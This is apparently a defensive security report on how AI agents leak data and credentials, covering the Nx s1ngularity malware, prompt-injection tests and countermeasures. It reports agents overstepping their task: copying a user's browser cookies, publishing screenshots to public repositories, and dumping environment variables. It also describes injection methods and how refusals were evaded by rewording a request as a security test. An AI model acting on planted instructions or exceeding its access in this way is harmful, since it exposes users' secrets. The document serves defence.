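Name lookups are easy to overlook because engineers tend to think of them as basic infrastructure. A sandbox with no internet access doesn't need to look up public names, so the provider can refuse those lookups. If the sandbox must reach a few services, the provider can answer lookups for those names alone. Monitoring can be a second defense, because a burst of lookups for long, unusual names under a single domain is hard to explain innocently.

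Blocking unknown domains is the broadest of these controls and the most disruptive, because a research agent has to visit sites that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic tried a compromise with Claude's tool for opening web pages. The tool accepted addresses from the user, search results and pages it had already opened, but refused any that the model had composed itself, which ruled out addresses with stolen text in them.

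Ayush Paul found a way around this, as Willison recounts in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. A malicious site offered the agent a page of links, one for each letter, and told it to find the user's profile by following the letters of the user's name. Every address was on a page that the agent had already opened, so the tool allowed each visit, and the site's log recorded the name one letter at a time. A ten-letter name takes ten visits. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic then closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched, although people constantly follow such links when they research a subject.

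### When a permitted service carries the data

A list of permitted domains works only if nobody can use those domains to pass data to an outsider. Willison calls finding such domains "a tricky proposition", and his collection gives several examples:

- Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from the Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. An attacker's form could record whatever arrived in the image's address, and the researchers collected text from dozens of private emails. Superhuman fixed it.
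- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could reach only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. A planted instruction supplied the attacker's Anthropic key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account there.
- Antigravity, Google's programming tool, had a default list that included webhook.site, a public service for recording incoming requests.

A domain name identifies the company that runs a service, but the attacker may be one of that company's customers. Alibaba's prompt is an even simpler case, because the agent was to send its answer to the same Alibaba domain it needed for its work. A better rule also checks the account. For example, a company could route requests to Anthropic through a program that accepts only the company's own key, so the upload to the attacker's account would fail.

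Even that doesn't help when the attacker can read the company's own account. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Trend Micro researcher Park describes an agent that sorts support tickets and can consult the company's database. The attacker files a ticket with hidden instructions. The agent reads it, looks up customers' authentication tokens and posts them in a comment on the ticket, where the attacker can read them. Park presents this as a realistic scenario and names no victim.

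None of the controls in this section would block that comment. The agent used its own account and contacted only the database and the ticket system, both of which it needs. The comment contained no image or link. Blocking the ticket system would stop the theft, but it would also stop the agent from answering customers.

The company has to restrict what the agent may read and publish for each ticket. Park points out that ordinary database permissions often cover whole tables, so an agent that can look up one customer can look up all of them. But databases such as PostgreSQL can restrict access row by row, so the company could let the agent read only the rows belonging to the customer who filed the ticket. The agent's account shouldn't be able to read authentication tokens at all, since no support reply needs one.

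The agent could also write its reply as an internal note for an employee to read before publishing. A filter can catch a token in the draft, but probably not a sentence about another customer's illness. An employee might miss that sentence too after approving two hundred harmless replies. Designs that restrict data by its origin would block the sentence, whatever its wording, because it came from another customer's record.

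## Malware that set the victim's own AI tools searching for secrets

EchoLeak and its successors manipulated assistants that users were already running, but malicious releases of the Nx software packages on 26 August 2025 launched the victims' AI tools. Developers use Nx to build and test large software projects, and it gets about 6 million installs a week. The malware collected credentials, asked any AI command-line tool on the computer to look for more files worth stealing, and published the results in the victim's GitHub account. The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the names of the repositories it created. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) describes it as the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools this way.

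### From one publishing token to 1,700 victims

The attackers got in through an automatic check that Nx's GitHub automation ran on proposed code changes. The check had full access to the repository, and a flaw in it let an outsider execute commands there. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the maintainers added the check on 21 August, and a security researcher publicly pointed out the flaw that night. The maintainers tried to remove the check the next day, but the vulnerable version remained reachable. On 24 August an attacker used it to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages to npm, and the malicious releases appeared two days later.

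Strumpflohner, in the maintainers' post-mortem *S1ngularity*, reports that the releases stayed on npm for four hours, while Kurmi puts it at just over five. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) records leaks continuing for about 15 hours, so some computers were still running copies after npm had removed the packages.

A script in the package ran automatically on installation. It copied GitHub tokens, npm tokens and the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and often include API keys. It uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. The attackers therefore needed no server of their own, and a company watching its network would have seen a developer's computer making its usual connections to GitHub.

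Victims could notice the theft, because a strange repository appeared in their account and the malware made some computers shut down whenever the user opened a new terminal. But the repositories belonged to individual developers, so employers' logs often didn't show them. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the company contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority had not known about the attack.

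| | GitGuardian's count | Wiz's count |
|---|---|---|
| Victims in the first wave | 1,079 repositories containing secrets | Over 1,700 users |
| Secrets in the first wave | 2,349, about half still valid | Over 2,000 |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | 33% | About 50% |
| Private repositories later made public | 10,767 | Over 6,700 |

The two companies probably differ because they collected different samples at different times. Both describe a second wave on 28 August, when the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 still worked, compared with about 1,100 in the first wave. On 31 August two compromised accounts began publishing more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

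### How the AI tools responded

The malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. When it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts switched off and asked it to list files that might be valuable. The attackers reworded this request twice during the attack.

GitGuardian counted 366 computers where the malware had targeted an AI tool, and the tool produced the list on only 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini refused fewer, so refusals probably explain less than half of the failures. Some requests failed because the user had no credit left or had not finished setting up the tool. Almost a quarter of the Gemini requests failed because Gemini could by default read only files in the current project. In many other cases, the tool searched only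 Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

Refusal is a weak defence because it depends on the wording of the request. The model can't detect whether the developer or a malicious script sent the request, and developers often have good reasons to look for configuration files. Refusals rose when the attackers described nearly the same task as a security test.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases that show the same weakness. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but refused less consistently when the operator split the work into harmless-looking tasks. In another case, it refused a request to report on dissidents, then complied after further prompting.

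An AI tool's refusal to search for secrets also can't protect anything that ordinary code can copy. The Nx malware took tokens and environment variables without using a model, and it could have copied whole folders for the attackers to search later with a model of their choice. Limiting an AI tool to one project folder is more dependable than relying on refusals, but it won't stop other programs from reading the rest of the disk.

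### What AI added to the search

AI added little to the Nx theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files that the AI searches produced, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,100 valid secrets that GitGuardian counted. The malware mostly asked the AI tools to look for file names and types, which a conventional script can match more reliably. The attack therefore doesn't show whether a model can pick out sensitive material by its meaning.

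In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) compared language models with conventional data loss prevention (DLP) tools on half a million emails from the energy company Enron and 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination.

| | Conventional tools | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found in the emails | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
| Share of reported passwords that were real | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
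| Cost of searching the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |
| Social security numbers found in the scans | 142 | 708 |

In the conventional search of the scans, text-recognition software read 369 of the numbers correctly, but the DLP tool then recognised only 142 of them, partly because converting the scans to text had separated numbers from their labels. The model read the page images directly and could make out even poor handwriting. When the researchers translated a sample of emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the DLP tool found less than a tenth as many passwords as in English, while the model's count changed by no more than 6%.

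The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each Enron employee's emails together and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly concluded that one man was having an affair with a colleague, because he discussed groceries with one woman and secret meetings with another. A keyword search would not have made that connection. The emails had been public for over twenty years, though, so the model may have learned about them in training.

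The test on personal photos avoids that problem. A researcher supplied 540 pictures from his own phone. The models extracted relatives' names, birth dates and addresses from scanned documents, and medical details from an invoice.

Models make mistakes when the material they seek is rare. In a search of a million random web images, a model flagged 210 as sensitive financial documents, but only 12 were. A thief can tolerate these errors, since checking 210 pictures takes a few minutes.

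In 2025, cost was a bigger obstacle. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably detect the affair, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. The researchers expected prices to keep falling. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheaper models they tested, already cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 and was better at finding passwords.

### Criminals and spies who sorted data with Claude

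By August 2025 criminals were using models to sort real stolen data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude extracted identity numbers, bank details and patient records from the stolen files, studied the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin. An example plan that Anthropic reconstructed included blackmailing an organisation's major donors separately.

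This confirms that a criminal found the sorting useful, but it doesn't show how accurate the sorting was or how much a person with ordinary search tools would have missed. Much of the material was in databases and financial records, which are easier to sort than private conversations.

Anthropic's 2026 report has a better example of selection by meaning. An operator aligned with the Chinese government had extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used them to profile people in Syria who might be open to recruitment as informants on Uyghur fighters, covering their money trouble, separation from family and political disillusionment. The operator specifically looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Claude also drafted approaches to the targets, so the operator was using the results. The operator spoke no Arabic and would have needed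 an Arabic speaker to do this work without a model.

In a separate case, a Russian espionage group used Claude to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, some of it from whole mailboxes. Anthropic can see what happens on its own service but often not what happens afterwards, so neither case shows how accurate the results were. But together with the tests by Carlini and colleagues, the two cases are strong evidence that models can find sensitive messages and documents in large collections.

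Banning accounts is a limited remedy. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models and kept working. A mailbox is now worth stealing even if it contains no passwords, because a thief no longer has to read all of it to find messages about an affair or a lawsuit. Handling credentials better protects these messages only by making them harder to reach.

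### Keeping secrets out of files

Strumpflohner advises developers to use a credential manager and keep plain-text keys out of configuration files. A search of the disk then finds no keys to copy. The Nx malware also read environment variables directly, so they need the same care. A developer can have the credential manager pass a key only to the program that needs it, rather than to every program the developer starts.

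This makes theft harder but doesn't prevent it. Malware running under the user's account can wait until the user unlocks the manager. Atomic Stealer, which was spread through OpenClaw skills, took passwords from the Mac's keychain. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) therefore also recommends using package managers that block installation scripts, or running the scripts in a sandbox. Blocking the script would have stopped the Nx malware before it searched anything, though some legitimate packages need such scripts to install.

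### One hour or three days

Suppose malware steals a one-hour token at a random moment in its lifetime. On average, the token has 30 minutes left. If the thief tries it 10 minutes after the theft, the chance that it still works is 50/60, or 83%. After 45 minutes the chance is 25%, and after an hour it is zero.

A permanent key works until someone revokes it. Most of the GitHub tokens in the Nx case remained valid for about three days, compared with the 30-minute average.

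Google Cloud describes a breach in which an employee's code editor updated an Nx plugin and the malware stole a long-lived GitHub token.

| Time after the theft | What the attackers did | With a one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Sent their first requests to the company's GitHub account | Possible only within the hour |
| Two days | Explored the account and extracted a second credential | Token expired |
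| Three days | Used that credential to enter AWS and make themselves administrators | No second credential to use |

The attackers used their administrator access to copy stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and make the company's internal repositories public. The company detected them three days after the theft and removed their access.

Making a token short-lived is not enough if it grants too many permissions. In the last step, the attackers entered AWS with temporary credentials that allowed them to create a new administrator. An automated attack could create one within seconds and then no longer need the original token. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, intruders went from a single developer token to full control of a company's cloud in about three hours.

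Google Cloud recommends short-lived tokens that give access only to named repositories, and deployment accounts that can't create users or roles. But short expiry times give little protection while malware remains on the computer. Anthropic describes a credential stealer that kept sending its operator each new login, so replacing stolen logins didn't help.

### Verified publishing

An expiring token would have made the original attack on Nx harder too, because the attackers stole the publishing token two days before they used it. Nx has since adopted npm's Trusted Publishing, which lets a project's automated build system publish releases without a stored token. A maintainer must also approve each release with a second login factor.

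Genuine Nx releases carried provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. The malicious ones had none, so the maintainers knew these releases had not come from Nx's build system. But people could still install them from npm. A package manager could have blocked them by refusing any release without provenance when earlier releases had it.

Provenance can't show that the code is safe. The Nx attackers had already run their own script inside the project's publishing process to steal the token, so under Trusted Publishing they might have released the malware from there with a valid signature. Manual approval protects better against that, provided the maintainer checks the release before approving it.

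Attackers have since obtained valid signatures. In September 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a compromised package with genuine Trusted Publishing provenance. A flaw in Trusted Publishing itself exposed more than 1,500 packages to attackers, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026).

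### Revoking stolen credentials

GitHub removed most of the public repositories within a day, but the stolen credentials still worked. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were valid on the morning of 28 August, and almost 80% on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the evening of the 30th only about 5% still worked. Owners had revoked far fewer in the previous three days, probably because many of them didn't know about the leak.

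The fastest remedy is therefore for the issuer to revoke credentials in bulk, but a victim usually holds credentials from several issuers. More than 40% of the leaked npm tokens (almost 100) still worked when Wiz published its analysis. A company needs a list of its keys, with the owner and issuer of each, so that it can revoke every key on an infected computer without first working out what the thief took. Canary tokens in private repositories can give it an earlier warning.

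*Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes malware from October 2026 that monitors the stolen GitHub token and deletes the user's home directory if someone revokes it. It is safer to shut down the infected computer and then revoke the token from a clean one. Cleaning the infected computer first would give the thief more time to use the token.

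## Agents that hold the user's logins

The Nx malware had to search for credentials, but people often give them to an agent so that it can work in their accounts. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests with mock websites and test accounts in which agents gave away passwords, API keys and other credentials. Both work for Okta, which sells software that companies use to control who can log in to what.

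### Orders from a stolen chat account

The tests focused on OpenClaw, the agent whose skills marketplace attracted a lot of malware. It runs on the user's computer, where it can read and write files, fetch web pages and, if the user allows it, run commands. Users can control it from a phone by messaging a bot in the chat app Telegram.

OpenClaw treats messages from the user's Telegram account as the user's own and can't verify who sent them. Someone who takes over the account can therefore give the agent any order the user could, without planting hidden instructions or breaking into the computer. A stolen account exposes its chats and, if an agent is attached, the files, saved passwords and logged-in services that the agent can reach.

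The chat is also a bad place to keep secrets. When a tester asked OpenClaw to set up a scheduled task on X, the agent asked for the user's login details in the Telegram chat. Chats with Telegram bots aren't end-to-end encrypted, so Telegram could read the details. Anyone who later got into the account could also find them in the chat history.

### What the agents disclosed

Some of the tests involved OAuth, which lets a program use an account with a token instead of the password. The program uses a long-lived refresh token to get new access tokens.

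| What the tester did | Model | What the agent disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website | dolphin-mistral:7b | Email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens, all typed into the email field |
| Had the agent act as an IT helpdesk administrator | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A saved Wi-Fi password, sent through a Telegram bot |
| Gave orders as a thief who had taken over the user's Telegram account | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | An OAuth refresh token, in a screenshot |
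| Asked for the refresh token of a test Gmail account | Not named | The token, followed by a warning that it was now exposed |

The Wi-Fi password came from Keychain, the Mac's password store. The user had chosen "always allow" for some items there, so the Mac released the password without another prompt.

In the screenshot test, the tester asked the agent to show the token in a window on the computer instead of in Telegram, and the agent agreed that this was safer. The tester then restarted the agent, which made it forget the conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent one that showed the token.

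Agents running on Claude often recognised suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation, but a restart removes that caution. Someone who controls the agent can also edit its long-term memory, so an investigator needs logs that the agent can't change.

No agent disclosed a session cookie, although one tried to copy some. When the tester asked it to search X, the agent opened a separate browser profile that wasn't logged in. It then accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from the user's own browser, but technical problems stopped it.

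Kirk and Daly don't report how many attempts each result took, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The pie shop result is also weak evidence about better models, because the model was small, was built without the usual restrictions, and may have misunderstood the form. Okta benefits if companies worry about agents' logins, but its main advice, to give agents less access and avoid long-lived tokens, follows from the results.

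### A password the browser filled in

A browser agent can give a password to a stranger who has no access to any of the user's accounts. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Mind the Web*. They built City-Explorer, a travel website where visitors can leave comments, and posted malicious instructions there as comments and images. They gave four agents (Do Browser, Browser Use, OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator) ordinary tasks, such as summarising the page.

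Do Browser is an extension that runs in the user's own browser. The planted text directed it to a Facebook login form, where the browser had automatically filled in the saved password. The form showed the password as dots, but the page's code contained the actual characters. The agent revealed them and sent them to the researchers' server, although the user had never given the agent the password.

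The planted text worked best when it looked like help with the task, such as a notice that a newer version of the page was available elsewhere. In tests with Browser Use, the attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Those rates cover attacks such as file theft and unwanted social media posts, but the only evidence for the password theft is one demonstration with a test account.

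The researchers reported their findings to all four makers. The paper records a reply only from Browser Use, which said that protection needs several layers, such as lists of permitted domains and accounts with limited privileges. The paper doesn't mention a fix for any of the four agents.

### Scores in 2026

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, also uses the user's existing logins. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's August 2025 pilot results, in which 23.6% of prompt injection attacks in 123 test cases succeeded without safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the attacks in an early test succeeded against its newer models, so the company replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers.

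In the new test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, with no additional safeguards. Anthropic then added probes that scan each page for likely injections and a classifier that compares each action the agent is about to take with what the user asked for. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. The best safeguards of November 2025 lowered Opus 4.5's rate only to 16.7%, so most of the improvement comes from better models and the newer safeguards.

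The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a similar result from the model's system card, in which no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but a test of this size can't rule out a small risk. If attacks worked 2.3% of the time, 129 randomly chosen attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty.

An attacker can also keep trying. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt had a 17.8% success rate, which rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

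PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in long office tasks. PromptArmor's commercial interest is opposite to Anthropic's, but both sets of results can be accurate because the tests used different attacks and tasks. A comment like the one on City-Explorer is now much less likely to work on Claude in Chrome, but that doesn't guarantee that a logged-in bank account is safe.

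### Instructions in a README file

Agents have to read instructions to install software, which makes malicious instructions harder to recognise. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Told Me to Do It* with README files, which introduce a software project and explain how to install it. They collected 500 from GitHub and inserted a step that sent a private file to an outside server. Then they had an agent follow the instructions. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an old model by 2026, and could use the computer's files, command line and network.

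The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the server. The success rate reached 85% and varied little with the programming language or the position of the inserted step. Direct orders worked better than suggestions, which the agent sometimes skipped as optional.

The agent was more cautious about email than about other ways of sending a file. In a small comparison, it uploaded the file in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven. The attacker gets the file either way, so this caution doesn't help much if the attacker can choose the method.

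Four other models complied 46% to 79% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers counted calls to a function that would have leaked data, but no files were sent. Another agent, OpenDevin, wrote the correct command to send the file, but an egress control in its sandbox blocked the connection.

Fifteen people also reviewed three altered README files each, and none identified the inserted step as suspicious. The researchers had asked them to improve the text's clarity, so people looking for an attack might be more likely to notice it.

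Kao and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are unreliable, but GPT-4o flagged 90% of the files with an inserted step and none of the harmless ones. When the step was on a linked page, it flagged only 30%. A scanner should therefore check linked pages before the agent follows them, though the detection samples were probably small.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also expose credentials when nobody is trying to steal them. *I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. An injection detector wouldn't catch this kind of leak, because there are no injected instructions to detect.

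Even an approval prompt can cause a leak. Lakera, a security company, explains that Claude Code offers an "allow always" option before running a new command. Choosing it saves the exact command in a settings file in the project folder. If the command contains a password, the file will too, and the developer may later publish it with the rest of the folder.

TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports a scan of about 46,500 software packages. The scan found this settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files contained live credentials. Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) reports that by November the security company Apiiro had found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 GitHub repositories. Developers can prevent these leaks by excluding the file from anything they publish and keeping secrets out of commands. They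 should also revoke any key in a published file, since deleting the file doesn't remove copies other people have made.

Pictures are harder to check. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that developers had asked agents for before-and-after pictures of their work. GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images to a proposed code change, so the agents created public repositories for the pictures and linked to them.

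In 93% of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, which the employer's checks didn't cover. Tools that search for leaked passwords usually scan text but not screenshots. A token without permission to create repositories would have prevented these leaks, whatever the agent's reason for creating one.

### Why a stolen cookie is enough

A website normally checks the password and second factor only at login. It then gives the browser a session cookie containing a long random value, which the browser sends back with every later request. The site recognises the user by that value, so a thief who copies it can send requests as the user without the password or the user's phone.

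Some sites also look for changes in location or browser type, but these are only clues, because honest users also travel and update their software. The cookie works until it expires or the site cancels it. Changing the password ends other sessions on some sites but not on others, so a victim should also use the site's option to sign out everywhere.

An agent doesn't have to copy the cookie to cause harm, since it can act inside the session that is already open. The main controls therefore protect against different things:

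| Control | Agent reveals a password | Thief copies a session cookie | Agent misuses an open session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Only passwords in that profile are at risk | Only sessions in that profile are at risk | Only accounts in that profile are at risk |
| Login broker | Prevented, if the agent can't read the login form | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Passkey | No password to reveal | Not prevented | Not prevented |
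| Device-bound session | Not prevented | Cookie soon stops working elsewhere | Not prevented |
| Fresh login for sensitive actions | A password alone may not be enough | Sensitive actions blocked | Sensitive actions blocked |

### Separate browser profiles

A browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and history. A user can create one for the agent and log in only to the accounts it needs. Comparing train times, for example, requires no logins.

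The agents in *Mind the Web* differed in their access to the user's logins and files. Do Browser inherited every login in the user's browser. Browser Use opened a clean browser with no logins, but it could read files on the computer, and the researchers used it to steal one. OpenOperator ran on a remote machine and had no access to the user's logins or files. OpenAI's Operator also ran remotely, but it could keep logins that the user had entered in earlier sessions.

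A separate browser profile on the same computer is a weak barrier if the agent can run commands. The agent in Okta's X test started in a clean profile and then tried to fetch cookies from the other one. A separate user account or a virtual machine gives better protection because the operating system can deny the agent access to the user's files. The user should still keep the mailbox out of the agent's profile where possible, because an agent that can read it can request a password reset for another account and open the link.

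### Login brokers

A login broker is a program that logs in for the agent without showing it the password. The agent asks to log in to a site, and the broker checks the site's address, enters the password and returns control when the login is complete. For a service that uses API keys, the broker can add the key to each request after the request leaves the agent.

In the Facebook case, the browser's autofill, like a broker, entered a password that the agent didn't know, but it did so on a page the agent could read. A broker must therefore block the agent's access to the page until the form is gone, or log in from a separate browser. It must also restrict each credential to a fixed address. Otherwise an agent could redirect a request and its key to an attacker's server, as users could with the LiteLLM flaw.

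Password stores provide less protection than brokers if they give the secret to the program that requests it. Kirk and Daly recommend Keychain and 1Password's command-line tool over unencrypted configuration files, which OpenClaw can read. This helps against someone who copies the files, but in their own tests an agent retrieved a password from Keychain because the user had permitted it.

OAuth also limits the damage by letting the user grant a token permission to read a calendar but not to send mail. A broker that holds the token and enforces those limits would be better still, because the agent would then have no useful credential to reveal.

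### Passkeys and device-bound sessions

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager. At login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it after the user confirms with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The site checks the signature with the public key.

The browser offers a passkey only to the site that created it, and the signed data includes the site's address, so a fake login page can't obtain a signature that works on the real site. This would have stopped the fake company portal in Walston's demonstration, where the victim typed a password into the agent's browser. A passkey also leaves no password for a form to display or an agent to repeat in chat. But many sites still accept a password or an emailed reset link as a fallback, and a thief can use whichever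 login method is weakest.

After the passkey login, the site still issues an ordinary session cookie. Device-bound sessions protect the session after login, and Google has developed a version for Chrome. The browser creates another key pair at login and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip where possible. The site issues cookies that last only minutes, and the browser has to sign a new challenge to renew them. A thief with a copied cookie can use it until it expires but can't renew it from another computer.

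This works only on sites that support it. It also does not protect against an agent that follows a thief's orders on the user's own computer, because the requests come from the right device with the right key.

### Logging in again for remote commands

A message from a Telegram account proves only that the sender controls that account. For dangerous commands, the agent's software should ask for separate proof, such as a passkey confirmation on the user's phone. A code sent to Telegram wouldn't help, because anyone who had taken over the account would receive it too.

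The software should ask each time the agent reads a stored credential, changes its own permissions or sends files to a new recipient. If it asks only once a day, a thief could use the agent for the rest of the day. It doesn't need to ask before the agent answers low-risk questions, such as those about the weather. The user will lose some convenience, but mostly for rare actions.

The check also has to run outside the agent, because someone who controls OpenClaw can change its settings and memory and remove any rule stored there. A separate program, under an account the agent can't change, can hold the credentials and release them only after confirmation. The user also needs a way to stop the agent without Telegram, since the thief may have locked the user out of it.

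### What an approval prompt has to show

An approval prompt asks the user before the agent acts. It can stop a theft only if the user sees enough to recognise one. A good prompt for sending data would show:

- the exact recipient, including the account and full web address
- the data itself, with every attachment
- whether the recipient or anyone else could open it without a login
- whether the request came from the user or from something the agent read

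Ordinary software should build the confirmation prompt from the action the agent is about to take, because planted text can also influence a summary written by the model. How the prompt displays the action matters too, since the prompt in the WhatsApp attack disguised the message. A prompt also can't show what a connector adds afterwards, such as postmark-mcp's hidden recipient.

Fixed rules in software should also determine when an agent asks the user for approval. OpenAI's Operator normally asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but Shapira and colleagues got it to post a planted comment without asking, after telling it to handle the task from start to finish while the user went for coffee. A rule requiring approval for every public post would not depend on how the model interpreted that instruction.

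### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them. If an agent prompts the user 100 times a day and encounters one real attack in a year of 250 working days, the user would see about 25,000 harmless prompts for each dangerous one. If it prompted the user only twice a day, the user would see about 500 and could reasonably spend half a minute on each.

Many users turn approval prompts off, as in the 401 sessions on the decoy relays. Others choose "always allow", which applies one decision to situations they haven't seen yet. The Wi-Fi password in Okta's test left the computer because of such a choice. An approval that expires after the task would be safer and nearly as convenient.

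Anthropic now lets Claude in Chrome approve actions automatically if its classifier labels them safe and consistent with the user's request. *Mind the Web* proposed a similar check in 2025. In its design, a second model is given the user's task and the planned action but not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Automating approvals should reduce user fatigue, and the test results are good.

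The classifier is less able to judge whether the user authorised an action when the request is vague. "Deal with my email while I'm out" could include forwarding a contract to a stranger, but "summarise today's email and don't send anything" rules that out. Removing the agent's permission to send email during the second task would stop it from forwarding the contract even if the classifier made a mistake.

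## Payment cards and identity documents: limited proofs in place of the originals

Some tasks require a payment or proof of the user's identity, so the user can't simply revoke the agent's permission to provide them. But the agent could carry a proof that covers only the task and is worth little to a thief. A plumber doesn't need a card number that works in every shop, and a website that checks ages doesn't need a picture of a passport.

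### A card number and a limited token

Suppose an agent pays a plumber's $180 invoice at an online checkout. If it types in the user's card number, expiry date and security code, these details may pass through the conversation with the model, and any router or model host on the way can copy them. A thief can then use the card wherever it is accepted, although the bank may ask for extra confirmation on some purchases.

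A payment token replaces the card number. The card network keeps the link between the two, so the agent and the shop don't handle the real number. EMVCo, the card networks' joint technical body, has a standard for tokens in mobile and online payments. When an agent makes the payment, the network or the bank can also limit the token to one merchant, one amount and a short time.

| | Card number typed by the agent | Token limited to the plumber, $180 and one hour |
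|---|---|---|
| Where a thief can spend it | Any shop that accepts the card | Only at the plumber's |
| Most a thief can spend | Whatever is left of the credit limit | $180 |
| How long a copy works | Until the owner cancels the card | One hour at most, or until first use if it works only once |
| What the owner has to replace | The card, and the details saved with every subscription | Only the token |

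The bank or card network has to enforce these limits. If a spending limit is only in the agent's instructions, planted text may override it, and a thief with the card number can ignore it.

Visa's April 2025 announcement, *Find and Buy with AI*, describes Visa Intelligent Commerce, a scheme for agents that combines tokens with spending limits and conditions set by the consumer. Mastercard launched a similar scheme, Agent Pay, in the same month. A token protects only the card, though. The agent still reads the invoice, which may show the user's address and what the plumber repaired.

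### How AP2 handles a purchase

The shop and the bank also need evidence that the user agreed to the purchase. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to provide it, and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products and assembles the order.
- The merchant supplies the order and completes the sale.
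- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details.
- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user the purchase and asks for approval. It must not use a language model.

The user's consent takes the form of two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the user agreed to buy these items. The Payment Mandate proves to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor that the user agreed to pay for them. When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

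1. The agent assembles an order with the merchant, which signs a record of it.
2. The credential provider tells the agent which payment methods the user has, for example "Mastercard ending in 4242", and the agent selects one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates. The trusted surface displays them, and the user approves. The signature comes from the user's own key or from one held by a trusted company that provides the agent.
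4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant compares the mandate with the order it signed and asks the processor to charge the user.
6. The merchant and the processor issue receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed order. If anyone changes an item or a price after the user approves the order, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails.

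AP2 also has an autonomous mode for users who don't want to wait. The user signs "open" mandates that include the agent's public key and set limits, such as one camera from a named shop for at most $50. When the agent finds a suitable camera, it signs the final mandates with its private key, and the merchant and the credential provider check that the purchase is within the limits.

### What a stolen copy is worth

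Under AP2, the merchant sees the order, while the credential provider sees the payment but only a hash of the order. The credential provider might try to identify the order by hashing likely combinations of products, so AP2 requires the merchant's signature to contain a random element that prevents this. In autonomous mode, the agent shows each party only the limits relevant to that purchase.

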